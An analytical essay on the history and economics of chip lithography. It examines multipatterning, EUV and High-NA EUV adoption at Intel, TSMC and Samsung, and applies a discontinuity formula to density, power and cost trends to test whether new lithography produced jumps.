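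Estimates of EUV's cost relative to multipatterning kept changing. Neisser and Wurm estimated in 2015 that EUV throughput still had to improve three- or fourfold to be cost-effective at 7 nm. In January 2017, Abercrombie cited estimates by the equipment maker Tokyo Electron in which a single EUV exposure cost more than any of the multipatterned immersion methods compared. A year later, Jones's model showed roughly equal costs at 7 nm, whereas EUV had been expected to save 30% at 14 nm, two nodes earlier.

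The model correctly predicted that multipatterning would become expensive. But anyone who used it as a forecast would have wrongly assumed that the new EUV machines would soon be fast and dependable enough. Dicker, de Bruin and colleagues (2015), writing for ASML when more was known about the machines' speed, placed the "sweet spot" for introducing EUV at 7 nm, which proved much more accurate.

### Intel's 10 nm process

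Intel relied on multipatterning more heavily than its rivals, and its 10 nm process reached the market about three years late. Intel originally planned to ship processors in the second half of 2016. In July 2015, it moved the date to the second half of 2017, and its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, cited the growing number of multipatterning steps (CRN, *Moore's Law Delay*). Intel shipped small volumes in early 2018 but postponed mass production, first to the second half of that year and then, in April, to 2019 (Shilov, 2018, *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*). In July 2018, it told investors to expect computers with the chips in shops for the 2019 holidays.

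The process was unusually ambitious. Krzanich said on Intel's *INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018) that the company had aimed to increase density 2.7 times over 14 nm, compared with 2.4 times for the previous step and a typical 1.5 to 2 times among competitors. The smallest wiring pitch fell from 52 nm to 36 nm, just below the 40 nm limit for double patterning, so the wiring needed SAQP or a third LELE pass. Semiconductor Digest (2017) had predicted that using SAQP for wiring would be "really ambitious", and expressed surprise when Intel did it.

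Krzanich attributed the poor yields to a combination of two decisions. This was Intel's last process without EUV, and some features needed four, five or six layers of patterning, which multiplied defects. Intel had also set its density target too high: "We think we bit off a little too much in this case." For 7 nm it planned to use EUV and return to a density factor of 2.4. On Intel's *INTC Q2 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Murthy Renduchintala, who answered questions about manufacturing, gave a broader explanation, that the difficulty was delivering all of the process's "revolutionary modules" at once, including the first use of cobalt for some of the wiring.

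TSMC's experience suggests that multipatterning alone did not cause Intel's delay. TSMC's 7 nm process had about the same density as Intel's 10 nm and also did not use EUV, yet it reached volume production first. TSMC kept its tightest wiring at 40 nm, where double patterning was enough. The transistors in Intel's process worked, and TechInsights' *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018) reports a density of 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre in one of the early chips, the full 2.7-fold gain. But Intel lacked a way to make them with few enough defects at an acceptable cost.

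Intel is an example of the buffer effect within a single firm. It could wait partly because its old process was still improving. Krzanich said refinements had raised performance by 70% over the life of the 14 nm node, giving the company "breathing room" to fix its yields.

A buyer who looked only at Intel's nodes would have seen density rise 2.7-fold in one step with the eventual move to 10 nm. That increase represents 2.9 years of progress at a doubling every two years, but Intel took about five years to deliver it. AI Impacts' formula therefore gives a value of about minus two years, so the step left Intel behind the old trend.

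## EUV lithography: when it was adopted and what changed

EUV reached chip factories in 2018 and 2019, more than thirty years after the first experiments and over a decade later than its developers had planned. Samsung and TSMC introduced it a few layers at a time, and their chip density stayed close to the trend that multipatterning had kept going.

### Three decades of development

In 1981 American researchers began testing whether extreme ultraviolet light, then called soft X-rays, could form images for microscopes and telescopes. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT started applying the idea to chips in 1984. When he presented his first results, the audience seemed unwilling to believe him, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). In 1986 Bell Labs asked the US government to support similar work, but the reviewers replied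 that nobody would ever need to print 100-nanometre features on silicon.

Intel disagreed, and its chief executive, Andy Grove, approved $200 million for EUV research in 1992. When the Department of Energy stopped funding its own programme a few years later, Intel led a consortium that committed $250 million to the national laboratories and aimed to have a machine ready for factories in 2004. In 1997, an industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates to succeed DUV. The three methods ranked above it, which used X-rays, electrons and ions, all failed to reach production. VerWey attributes the candidates' fates mainly to economics, since a lithography machine has to print many wafers an hour for years with little downtime.

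The industry first expected to adopt EUV at the 45 nm node, then at 28 nm, then at 16 or 14 nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV*. One conference speaker predicted in 2005, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." ASML shipped two prototypes to research centres in 2006, a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010 and the first production model in 2013. Suppliers had quoted $15 million to $20 million per machine in 2001, but by 2010 the price was $120 million. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, which left ASML as the only supplier. In 2012 Intel invested $4 billion in ASML, and Samsung and TSMC invested $1 billion each, partly to fund further EUV research.

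VerWey notes that engineers' success in extending DUV in the early 2000s made the EUV programme less urgent. DUV let chipmakers keep shrinking their chips while EUV was delayed, which probably lengthened the delay by giving them less reason to spend heavily on a replacement.

### Light, speed and uptime

Most of the last decade of work went into the light source. A generator sends 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum, where a weak laser pulse flattens each droplet and a strong one turns it into a plasma that emits light at 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to steer it through the vacuum with mirrors, and each mirror absorbs about 30% of what reaches it. Ten reflections would leave less than 3% of the light.

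The wafer's coating needs a minimum amount of light energy, called the dose, so a dim source means a slow machine. ASML's pre-production machines had a source power of about 10 W, and the company set 250 W as the level for mass production. Fomenkov (2016), in *EUVL Exposure Tools for HVM*, gave the relationship that guided the work:

EUV power ∝ laser power × conversion efficiency × (1 − power reserve)

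ASML needed 25 times as much EUV power and planned three changes that would together provide about 22 times as much. Doubling the laser power would double the output. Raising conversion efficiency, the share of the laser's energy that becomes usable EUV light, from 1% to 6% would multiply it by 6. Cutting the reserve, the power that the machine holds back to keep every exposure equal, from 50% to 10% would multiply it by 1.8. The gain in efficiency came mainly from the weak first pulse.

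In early 2016 customers' EUV machines ran at 80 W. One machine at TSMC averaged 518 wafers a day over four weeks and was available 70% of the time (Jones 2016, *TSMC and Intel on the Long Road to EUV*). Immersion machines could print 175 to 275 wafers an hour (Shilov 2016, *EUV Lithography Makes Good Progress, Still Not Ready for Prime Time*). Even with four passes per layer, an immersion machine running without a break could finish 1,050 to 1,650 wafers a day, two to three times as many as the EUV machine.

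ASML reached a source power of 250 W in 2017, enough for 125 wafers an hour. *EUV Source for Lithography* (Fomenkov, 2018) reports that by November 2018 customers were running several machines at that power, and that output at one site averaged more than 1,000 wafers a day for six weeks. The availability of the newest model rose from 40% in spring 2018 to between 70% and 80%. In June 2019 Intel's Turkot (2019) reported that the machines were meeting their uptime targets, although particles still landed on the masks unpredictably.

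ASML published higher speeds than its customers got. It demonstrated 85 wafers an hour in 2016, above the break-even threshold of 50 to 60 that IMEC's cost model gave for the lowest wiring layers. But TSMC's 518 wafers a day came to about 22 an hour, on an older model of scanner. Downtime explains some of the difference, and dose explains more. ASML tested with a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre. Lithographers told Jones, for his talk *The Impact of EUV on the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, that they expected to need about 30 at 7 nm and, without better coatings, about 70 at 5 nm. A forecaster who put ASML's speed into a cost model would have predicted break-even too early.

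### Too expensive or not ready?

Jos Benschop started ASML's EUV programme in 1997. In Hofman (2022), *Making EUV*, he says that after 2010 the basics of the machine were in place, but ASML struggled to make it productive enough to be affordable. He had once predicted volume production in 2006, and in 2019 he admitted to being 13 years late.

However, a discount could not have brought EUV into mass production in 2016. A factory that makes 40,000 wafers a month, the size Jones assumes in his cost model, and uses EUV for five layers needs about 6,700 exposures a day. At 518 wafers a day per machine, that takes 13 machines, and customers worldwide were running only eight of that model in mid-2016. At the 1,000 wafers a day of late 2018, seven machines would have been enough, and customers had 34. Other equipment was late too. According to slides from EUV Litho, Intel rated six of the eight supporting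 technologies, such as mask inspection, as ready or nearly ready in June 2017, but one still had significant gaps.

EUV was not ready until about 2012. From 2013 to 2017 it was too slow and too expensive, both for the same reason. The patterns were good by then, and Intel reported in 2016 that EUV gave yields as good as immersion on a test line. "Deferred for cost" describes EUV well only from 2018, and only for the companies that chose to keep waiting.

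For leading-edge processors, that period lasted a year or two, so EUV is weaker evidence about long deferrals than its history suggests. While chipmakers stayed with the old method, laboratories did not build up a large stock of proven, affordable capability. ASML's engineers improved the machines until they broke even, and the first buyers adopted them at about that point.

Chipmakers might also never have needed EUV machines. Jones (2016), in *EUV is coming but will we need it?*, pointed out that makers of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, had stopped shrinking their patterns and started stacking memory cells vertically. He thought processor makers might do the same before EUV was ready. He was right about flash memory, and in 2020 he still expected its makers not to use EUV. Processors did need EUV, but the flash memory example shows that a deferred technology will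 not necessarily be adopted.

### Samsung, TSMC and Intel

Samsung designed its 7 nm process around EUV from the start. SemiWiki (2017) noted that this choice made the launch date uncertain and would keep Samsung's 10 nm process in use longer. Samsung began 7 nm production in October 2018. Samsung (2018) said the process needed about 20% fewer masks than it would have without EUV, and used chip area up to 40% more efficiently than its 10 nm process.

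TSMC instead started volume production of N7 in April 2018 with immersion machines of a kind it already had, and more than 50 customer designs were due by the end of the year (Shilov, 2018, *TSMC Kicks Off Volume Production of 7nm Chips*). N7+ followed in 2019 and used EUV for up to four non-critical layers, mostly to speed up production and to learn how to run the machines (Shilov, 2018, *TSMC: First 7nm EUV Chips Taped Out*). Its yields matched those of N7 within two quarters (Shilov, 2019, *TSMC: N7+ EUV Process Technology in High Volume*). TSMC then used EUV for up to five layers in N6 and up to 14 in N5, both of which entered volume production in 2020.

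Samsung adopted EUV first but gained no density advantage over TSMC. Jones's slides for the 2020 talk *Economics in the 3D Era* gave Samsung's 7 nm process 100.6 million transistors per square millimetre and TSMC's N7, which did not use EUV, 101.9 million. At 5 nm, TSMC had 185 million and Samsung 134 million. TrendForce's *Decipher TSMC's Calm Take on High-NA EUV Lithography Machines* (2024) reports that yield problems with the early EUV process allowed TSMC to overtake Samsung. Samsung did sell the first products with EUV-made chips, the Galaxy Note10 phones of 2019, according to ASML's own history.

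Intel had paid more than anyone else for EUV's development but was the last of the three to adopt it. Mark Bohr, one of its senior engineers, had believed that even 7 nm chips were possible without EUV, according to eeNews Europe. In 2017 Britt Turkot, who managed Intel's EUV work, said the technology was not ready for volume production and might not be in time for Intel's 7 nm node, SemiWiki reported. Intel had designed its delayed 10 nm process without EUV. Jones assumed in early 2018 that Intel would add EUV to an improved version of that process in 2019, but Intel waited for the next node and started selling its first processors made with EUV in December 2023.

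A chipmaker sets its design rules years before a node ships. If it decides against a technology, it may have to wait until its next node to adopt it, and longer if that node is late. Intel's delay in adopting EUV therefore had little to do with the price of EUV after 2018. TSMC reduced the risk of such a delay by introducing EUV in variants of a node that was already working.

### One layer at a time

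A chipmaker can decide separately for each layer whether to use EUV. In a 2018 talk, Jones described how he expected chipmakers that started from an immersion process, like TSMC, to proceed. In the table, contacts connect the transistors to the wiring, and vias connect one wiring layer to the next.

| Layer | 7 nm without EUV | 7 nm, first EUV version | 7 nm, denser EUV version | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
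| Fins | SAQP | SAQP | SAQP | SAQP |
| Gates | SADP | SADP | SADP | SADP |
| Contacts | 3 immersion exposures | EUV | EUV | EUV |
| Vias | 3 immersion exposures | EUV | EUV | EUV |
| Finest wiring | SADP | SADP | EUV | EUV |
| Number of EUV layers | 0 | 5 | 9 | 11 to 12 |

Chipmakers adopted EUV first for contacts and vias because it saved the most there. In Jones's plan, the first five EUV layers each replaced three immersion layers, but the next four each replaced only two. Contacts and vias also tolerate mask defects better. A mask blank in 2016 had around 20 defects, and an engineer could shift a pattern of small holes so that the defects did not print. Fins never switched to EUV because their pitch at the 5 nm node was 20 nm, a half-pitch of 10 nm, which is finer than the 13 nm that an EUV machine can print in one exposure.

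TSMC used fewer EUV layers than Jones had expected at 7 nm (four or five instead of nine) and more at 5 nm (14 instead of 12). Jones also forecast that wafers with at least one EUV layer would make up 2.75% of all logic wafers of the standard large size in 2019, 5.4% in 2020 and 8.5% in 2021.

He wrote that switching to EUV was "probably not a cost reduction at least initially", and that chipmakers were doing it for a shorter production cycle, better-placed edges and cleaner patterns. Each exposure, with its related steps, takes about a day and a half, so replacing 15 exposures with five saves about 15 days. If those benefits were decisive, the first adopters switched when EUV was close to break-even on cost, as theory predicts.

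N6 shows what EUV does when nothing else changes, because a customer can move an N7 design to it unchanged. According to TSMC, the chip then stays exactly the same size, and the yield improves because the process has fewer masks. TSMC's 2019 annual report adds that production takes less time. Only customers who redesign their chips with N6's smaller building blocks get the 18% higher density that TSMC advertises.

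The gain from using EUV on an unchanged design is modest. If each step spoils 0.5% of the chips and five EUV exposures replace 15 immersion exposures, saving ten steps would raise the number of working chips by about 5%. If the cost per transistor falls by 28% every two years, as Jones's model suggests for this period, a 5% saving equals about four months of ordinary progress. TSMC has not published the actual gain, but it would have to be many times larger to show up as a jump.

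### EUV in memory chips

Samsung's experience with DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, shows what can happen to a company that adopts EUV too early. Samsung was the first to use EUV in DRAM, for a single layer in a generation called D1z. *Samsung D1z LPDDR5 DRAM with EUV Lithography (EUVL)* (Choe, 2021) confirmed this in chips on sale. The Korean trade outlet The Elec reported that Samsung's memory cell was 3.4% smaller than the one in Micron's chip of the same generation, which Micron made without EUV.

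Patel, Koch and Graphein (2023), in *ASML Dilemma*, argue that Samsung had led the industry for most of two decades and lost its lead at D1z because it adopted EUV "far too quickly (among other issues)". They wrote that, near the end of 2023, Micron made the densest DRAM in the world and was still using DUV. Lee (2025) reports that Samsung had since cut the planned number of EUV layers in its sixth generation of this class of DRAM from eight or nine to six or seven. A Samsung official told Lee that people inside the company regretted rushing to introduce EUV.

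Samsung's rivals waited longer to adopt EUV. SK hynix began using it in 2021, and Lee reports that the delay improved its yields and profit margins. Micron cancelled an order for an EUV machine and left logic chipmakers to do the learning, as Hutcheson puts it in *Memory Lithography and Product Strategy*. It eventually adopted EUV for one layer of its sixth-generation DRAM. In February 2025 it was the first to ship samples of that generation, according to Fan and Chen in *Micron leads sixth-generation DRAM samples*.

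The evidence linking EUV to Samsung's troubles comes from analysts' judgement and unnamed insiders, and Samsung had other problems at the time. DRAM was also unlikely to gain much from EUV. Its density had grown more slowly since about 2015 because engineers were struggling to shrink the capacitor that stores each bit, a problem that finer printing does not solve. Still, EUV was available to three competing companies, and the one that used it first gained almost nothing in cell size. The companies that waited benefited, as some models of technology adoption predict.

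### Testing for a jump in density

EUV cut the wavelength by a factor of 14 in one step, and the smallest half-pitch a single exposure could print by a factor of about three. If the density of finished chips had followed either measure, it would have jumped sharply above its trend.

TSMC first used EUV in N7+, which came about a year after N7 and is only 15% to 20% denser. N5, the first node to use EUV widely, came two years after N7 and is about 1.8 times as dense, so density grew by 35% a year. N7, which did not use EUV, is about three times as dense as N16 according to TSMC and 2.8 times as dense according to Jones. On Jones's figure, density grew by 41% a year between 2015, when N16 entered production, and 2018.

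AI Impacts' formula, in its logarithmic form, gives the size of the discontinuity at N5:

size in years = ln(185.5 ÷ 101.9) ÷ ln(1 + earlier growth rate) − 2

The result depends on the earlier trend, and there are several reasonable ways to measure it.

| Earlier trend | Growth per year | Discontinuity at N5 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's own nodes, N16 to N7 | 41% | −0.3 years |
| All nodes with finned transistors, Jones's estimate | 29% | +0.4 years |
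| Densest process on the market: Intel's 14 nm (Intel's figure) to N7 | 28% | +0.4 years |
| The same, with Jones's figure for Intel's 14 nm | 17% | +1.8 years |

The last two rows differ because Intel put the density of its 14 nm process at 37.5 million transistors per square millimetre, whereas Jones put it at 54.2 million. Jones's 29% trend also includes N5 itself, which makes any jump look slightly smaller. Even the largest of these results is far below the ten-year jump that AI Impacts counts as moderate. On a trend of 29% a year, N5 would have needed about 21 times the density of N7 to reach it.

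TSMC's first chips made with EUV, on the N7+ process, fell slightly short of the 29% annual trend. They gained 15% to 20% in one year, a discontinuity of −0.5 to −0.3 years.

EUV did not speed up density growth either. *Economics in the 3D Era*, the written version of Jones's talk on SemiWiki, reports that density grew by 33% a year with the older flat transistors and by 29% with finned ones. Jones expected 16% a year from the next transistor design and 11% from the one after that, assuming that chipmakers use EUV throughout. It is hard to say how much slower growth would have been without EUV, but he estimated that a 5 nm process would have needed 111 masks with immersion alone, compared with 70 with EUV. Like multipatterning before it, EUV seems to have kept the old trend going as the cheaper method reached its limits.

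### Power and cost

Power efficiency improved more slowly at the EUV nodes than before them. By TSMC's figures, N7 uses 55% less power than N16, so computing per unit of energy rose 2.2-fold in three years, or about 30% a year. N7+ uses about 10% less power than N7. N5 uses 20% less than N7 at the same speed, so efficiency rose 25% in two years, or 12% a year. AI Impacts' formula, applied to efficiency, gives N5 a discontinuity of about −1.2 years.

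This does not show that EUV made chips less efficient. Semiconductor Engineering notes that shrinking a transistor has not automatically reduced its power use since the 90 nm node. Efficiency therefore depends heavily on changes to the transistor's design and materials, which a printing technology like EUV can do little about, so forecasters should not have expected EUV to bring a leap in efficiency.

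Jones's model provides the only consistent series for cost per transistor. Between the 130 nm and 28 nm nodes, each node cost 0.6 times as much per transistor as the one before. The decline slowed at 20 nm and 16 nm because manufacturers such as TSMC chose not to shrink their first finned transistors. Jones estimated a ratio of 0.72 per node from there to a node he called 2.5 nm, and 0.87 after that. Manufacturers adopted EUV in the middle of the 0.72 period, with no visible change in the ratio.

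If N5 followed that average exactly, its wafers cost about 31% more than N7 wafers, since they held 1.82 times as many transistors at 0.72 times the cost per transistor (1.82 × 0.72 ≈ 1.31). The higher wafer cost offset part of the benefit of higher density, but most of it still reached buyers.

The later nodes in this series are forecasts, and the model leaves out yield, packaging, design and mask sets. Including yield would probably favour EUV, as N6 suggests. Including masks and design would raise the estimated cost for small customers at any advanced node. Jones put the cost of a 7 nm mask set at $10.5 million, which makes each wafer 18 times as expensive for a customer who needs 100 wafers as for one who needs 100,000. But to match ten years of progress, at a cost ratio of 0.72 per two-year node, the cost per transistor would have had to fall to about a fifth of its expected level, and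 none of the omitted items is likely to have had an effect that large.

EUV kept improving after its adoption. TrendForce reports that by 2024 TSMC had ten times as many EUV machines as in 2019 and produced 30 times as many wafers with them, so output per machine about tripled, growing roughly 25% a year. This had a smaller effect on the cost of a finished chip, because lithography is one cost among many and EUV prints only some of the layers.

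### One company's catch-up

A critic could point to Intel, whose customers went from processors made without EUV in 2022 to processors that relied on it in 2023. To those customers, the change might well have looked like a jump caused by a technology that had been available for years.

Jones's density figures can be used to test whether EUV produced a jump at Intel. He gave Intel's 14 nm process 54.2 million transistors per square millimetre in 2014 and its 10 nm process 106 million in 2019, a growth rate of 14% a year. In 2020 he expected Intel's first EUV node to reach 208 million in 2021, which would have put Intel three years ahead of its own trend. Intel was two years late, which reduces the lead to one year, or less if the process was less dense than Jones expected.

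Intel's trend is also the wrong one for forecasting what chips can do. TSMC had reached 185 million with N5 in 2020, and Jones expected its next node to reach 266 million, so a process with 208 million in 2023 would not have been the densest on the market. It affected competition by giving Intel's customers chips closer to those that TSMC's customers already had.

A jump at the frontier produces something better than anyone had before. When a company catches up, the better product already exists elsewhere, and the size of the step depends mainly on how far behind the company had fallen. Forecasters can often see such steps coming because they can measure the gap between the company and its rivals, but they still have to guess when the company will close it. In Intel's case, that guess was off by years.

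## High-NA EUV: a delay still under way

Chipmakers are now deferring High-NA EUV, as they once deferred standard EUV, so the break-even argument can be applied before anyone knows the outcome. Intel expects the new machines to print features up to 1.7 times smaller than standard EUV machines can, which would allow up to 2.9 times the density in two dimensions. But Intel projects that 14A, the node for which it planned to introduce the machines, will be only 30% denser than its current node, 18A, according to Converge Digest. The projected gain is smaller partly because chipmakers already use several standard exposures for their finest patterns, and partly because only a few layers would benefit from the new machines.

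### What one exposure costs

A High-NA machine costs close to twice as much as a standard EUV machine, according to Patel and Koch (2025) in *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Rallies' *TSMC Delays High-NA EUV Adoption Until 2029, Opens Arizona Packaging Plant* reports that TSMC has cited a price above €350 million. The cost per exposure matters more to a chipmaker choosing how to print a layer. At a conference in early 2025, IBM estimated this cost from simulations and its work at a High-NA laboratory in Veldhoven. Patel and Koch conclude from IBM's data that one High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as a standard one.

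On exposure costs alone, High-NA is therefore 25% more expensive than the old method when it replaces two exposures and 17% cheaper when it replaces three. But each standard exposure also comes with etching and deposition steps, and High-NA removes some of those too. IBM put the cost of a four-mask process at 1.7 to 2.1 times that of a single High-NA pass, compared with 1.6 times for the exposures alone. The table shows the cost of the old method divided by the cost of High-NA, so High-NA is cheaper where the number is above 1. The last column scales IBM's four-mask range down in proportion for two and three masks.

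| Standard exposures replaced | Exposures only | With the related processing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 to 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.7 to 2.1 |

Two-mask processes usually need less extra work per mask than four-mask ones, so the true value for two masks is probably at the lower end of its range. Patel and Koch likewise conclude that High-NA is cost-effective only when it replaces at least three masks.

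ASML and Intel object that this kind of analysis ignores the value of a simpler process (van Gerven, 2025, *Semianalysis upholds its high-NA EUV cost-effectiveness analysis*). Intel's example is a wiring layer that took three standard exposures and more than 40 process steps. One High-NA exposure replaces all three exposures, and IBM's figures suggest that it needs about half as many steps. If each exposure and its related steps take a day and a half, as Jones estimated for earlier nodes, simplifying three such layers would shorten production by about nine days. Patel and Koch reply that a simpler process is not always cheaper. Nine days are worth more to a chipmaker short of capacity than to one with idle machines, so the two sides may be describing different customers.

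### What could move the break-even point

The ratio of 2.5 is more than a year old, and High-NA machines have since become faster. The production model that Intel accepted in late 2025 prints about 175 wafers an hour, roughly 60% more than the earlier research model, according to More Than Moore's *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (2026). If IBM assumed the research model's speed, the ratio has probably fallen. A drop of only 20%, to 2, would make one High-NA exposure cost the same as two standard exposures, even without counting the saved processing.

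The largest planned improvement concerns the mask. High-NA optics magnify the pattern by different amounts in the two directions, which halves the area that a machine can print at once, from 858 to 429 square millimetres. A larger chip needs two exposures, which the chipmaker must stitch together. Masks twice as long would restore the full area. ASML's chief technology officer, Marco Pieters, expects them to raise the machines' productivity by 40%, as Nellis, in *ASML to work with major chipmakers to use latest tools*, reports for Reuters. If 70% of the cost of an exposure depends on machine time, the ratio would then be

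2.5 × (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 1.4) = 2.0

The industry has used 6-inch masks since the 1980s, and Patel and Koch note that suppliers would have to rebuild nearly all of their mask equipment for larger ones. ASML and TSMC aim to have a pilot line for the larger masks by 2031 and to use them in production by 2033.

The break-even point can also move because the old method becomes more expensive. ASML reportedly plans to raise the price of its standard EUV machines, according to *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* (Shilov, 2026). ASML is the only supplier of both kinds of machine, so it can bring the switch forward without improving High-NA. Chips would not get cheaper as a result, but a forecaster could easily mistake the switch for progress.

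### Why TSMC is waiting

TSMC plans to introduce A14 in 2028 and A13 and A12 in 2029, all without High-NA machines. Kevin Zhang said the company would adopt them once they offered a "meaningful, measurable benefit", and pointed out that A14 improves substantially without them. According to Tom's Hardware, A14 is 20% denser than N2 for a typical mix of circuits and up to 23% denser for logic alone. *TSMC skips high-NA for A14* (van Gerven, 2025) quotes Zhang as saying that A14 also keeps "similar complexity in terms of processing steps" and that TSMC tries to add as few masks as possible with each generation.

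If TSMC can do that, few of its layers need three standard exposures, and High-NA would raise the cost of most of the others. Patel and Koch caution that the three-mask wiring layers they analyzed are from Intel's process and that TSMC may not have any. Intel and TSMC could therefore reach different conclusions about High-NA and both be right.

Their customers differ too. Companies such as Nvidia design data-centre chips of up to about 800 square millimetres, which TSMC could print with High-NA only by stitching. Intel has so far used the machines for laptop processors. Intel and ASML reported in 2025 that stitching carried no penalty, but Patel and Koch were unsure whether chip designers would accept stitching.

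TSMC has enough money for lithography. *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (LaPedus) quotes analysts at the bank TD Cowen, who estimated that TSMC would get 38 of the 88 EUV machines ASML ships in 2027 and would have liked about 45. TSMC wants more standard machines than it can get and still declines the High-NA ones, so it presumably thinks the standard machines are better value.

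ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts in July 2026 that High-NA would have a cost advantage once it was as mature as standard EUV. Raaijmakers (2026), in *TSMC waits, Intel pays for high-NA EUV*, thought ASML and TSMC were negotiating through the media. Six weeks later, TSMC announced its 2030 date together with the joint project on larger masks. Patel and Koch had pointed out in 2025 that larger masks were not in ASML's direct financial interest, since a customer could buy one machine instead of two. TSMC may therefore have won better terms by refusing to buy early, a benefit of waiting that the investment models leave out.

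TSMC has not named its first High-NA node, though *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* (Tom's Hardware) describes A10 or A11 as likely. TSMC expects to use more High-NA layers as transistors become more complex, much as it did with standard EUV. In November, *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target* (Huang, 2026) still gave the same dates for TSMC's plans.

### One processor made two ways

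Intel designed 18A for standard EUV, and the node does not need High-NA. But the company planned to try High-NA machines on 18A products in 2025, and the processors with High-NA layers that it began shipping in July 2026 are 18A laptop chips called Panther Lake. Intel can also print those layers on standard EUV machines.

This is almost a controlled comparison, because the two versions share the chip design, the transistors and most of the layers. Any consistent difference between them should come from how Intel prints the selected layers. TSMC's N6 also took unchanged designs, but it was a different process from N7, whereas both versions of Panther Lake use 18A. ASML announced matching yields in July, and ASML (2026) reported in September that performance "meets or exceeds" that of comparable layers made with standard EUV. More Than Moore reports that Intel does not plan to sell the High-NA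 processors under a separate name, so laptop buyers will not know which version they have.

Intel and ASML announced the results of this comparison without the measurements behind them, and Intel chooses which wafers go to which machine. Its engineers also designed the layers for standard EUV, so the comparison cannot measure what a chip designed for High-NA would gain. It is still good evidence that chips do not suddenly improve when a manufacturer replaces one machine with the other.

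It gives even less information about cost. In Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), chief financial officer Dave Zinsner said the company had cut the cost of its main Panther Lake version by about 50% since the start of the year and expected to cut another 20% by year-end. He attributed lower wafer costs across Intel's newer nodes to higher yields, faster production and larger volumes. A saving of a few per cent on some High-NA layers would be too small to detect in such a steep decline.

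Intel's decision to use the machines also does not prove that they have reached break-even. Intel bought its first machines for research, and once it had paid for them, printing products in their spare hours cost relatively little. It was also struggling to meet demand, and ASML quoted Intel's manufacturing chief, Naga Chandrasekaran, as saying that the machines gave customers more output. ASML says Intel has put more than a million wafers through High-NA machines, but that total includes tests and research.

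Intel also gains experience. More Than Moore suggests that Intel chose a node that could work without High-NA so that its engineers could learn to use the machines before Intel needed them, much as TSMC learned to run standard EUV machines on N7+. Intel was late to adopt standard EUV, so it has particular reason to avoid a late start with High-NA.

### Memory makers plan for 2028

ASML (2026) announced that Samsung plans to use High-NA to mass-produce DRAM by 2028, and described this as an industry first. Nellis reports that SK hynix is aiming for the same year; the company installed its first commercial High-NA system in late 2025. In July, LaPedus listed Micron as still evaluating the technology. Samsung and SK hynix could thus adopt High-NA in mass production about two years before TSMC.

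The halved printing area matters less for DRAM, because the chips are small. But the capacitor problem that kept EUV from increasing DRAM density much remains, and ASML promises Samsung a simpler process and greater efficiency without giving a figure for density. Samsung was also the first to use standard EUV in DRAM, and this seems to have hurt it. It plans to be first again, and a close rival is targeting the same year. This fits the models in which competition pushes firms to adopt early, which makes a jump less likely.

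### What to expect from Intel's 14A

Intel plans to begin early production of 14A in the second half of 2027 and increase production in 2028. In October 2026 it confirmed that High-NA was part of its volume manufacturing and said its next Arizona factory was on track for mass production by late 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*.

Chandrasekaran said customers could have 14A chips made with the older machines without changing their designs, Calcalist reports. High-NA therefore cannot be what makes 14A denser than 18A, and any gain from it has to come from cost, production speed or yield. More Than Moore expects Intel to offer High-NA as a faster service, probably at extra cost, which would be odd if the method had become much cheaper.

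Patel and Koch found a cost advantage for High-NA in only about three of 14A's roughly 100 layers. Using High-NA to replace three exposures saves 17% to 37% of a layer's cost. If those three layers made up 15% of a wafer's cost, five times their share of the layer count, the wafer would become 3% to 6% cheaper. Jones expected the cost per transistor to fall by 13% per node at this stage. At that rate, with two years per node, the saving equals four to ten months of progress.

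A much larger saving would contradict the break-even model. If High-NA made wafers 20% cheaper, the gain would equal about three years of progress, and TSMC would appear to have waited well past break-even. A ten-year discontinuity would require the cost per transistor to fall to half its expected level.

The density forecast is also modest. Growth of 30% over the two to three years between 18A and 14A is slightly below the 16% a year that Jones expected for this type of transistor. Even if Intel somehow achieved the full 2.9-fold increase at 14A, density would be only four or five years ahead of that trend.

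TSMC's first High-NA node is a harder test for the model because TSMC's recent density trend is slower. A13 is about 6% denser than A14, which comes a year earlier. If density kept growing at that rate and TSMC's 2030 node were twice as dense as A13, AI Impacts' formula would give a discontinuity of just over ten years. To double density, TSMC would have to use High-NA to shrink most of the chip at once, but it has said that it will add High-NA layers gradually.

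## Chiplets: an old idea adopted when large chips became too expensive

Chipmakers can also put more transistors into a product without shrinking them, by joining several dies in one package. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a chiplet is a die designed to work with others as if they were one large chip. IBM sold computers built from multi-die packages in 1981. Such packages became standard for large processors only after AMD (Advanced Micro Devices), Intel's main rival, adopted them for its EPYC server processors in 2017.

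Moore (1965) had explained the economics even earlier, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the package over more of them but also makes a defect more likely, so at any time some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He added that it might be cheaper to build large systems out of smaller functions in separate packages.

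### Why single dies kept winning

Each processor in IBM's 3081 mainframe had eight water-cooled modules, each holding up to 118 chips, according to Datapro's *IBM 3081* (1981). Glenn's Museum's *IBM MCM Technology* reports that a chip held about 704 circuits, so each processor had at most about 660,000 circuits. Assuming four transistors per circuit, that is at most about 2.7 million transistors. Intel's Pentium had 3.1 million on one die in 1993.

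IBM kept building multi-chip modules for another decade. Its ES/9000 mainframe of 1991 packed 121 chips into a module and cost up to $22 million, but *Teardown of a logic chip from a vintage IBM ES/9000 mainframe* (2021) notes that mainframes by then faced growing competition from microprocessors, which fit a whole processor on a single chip.

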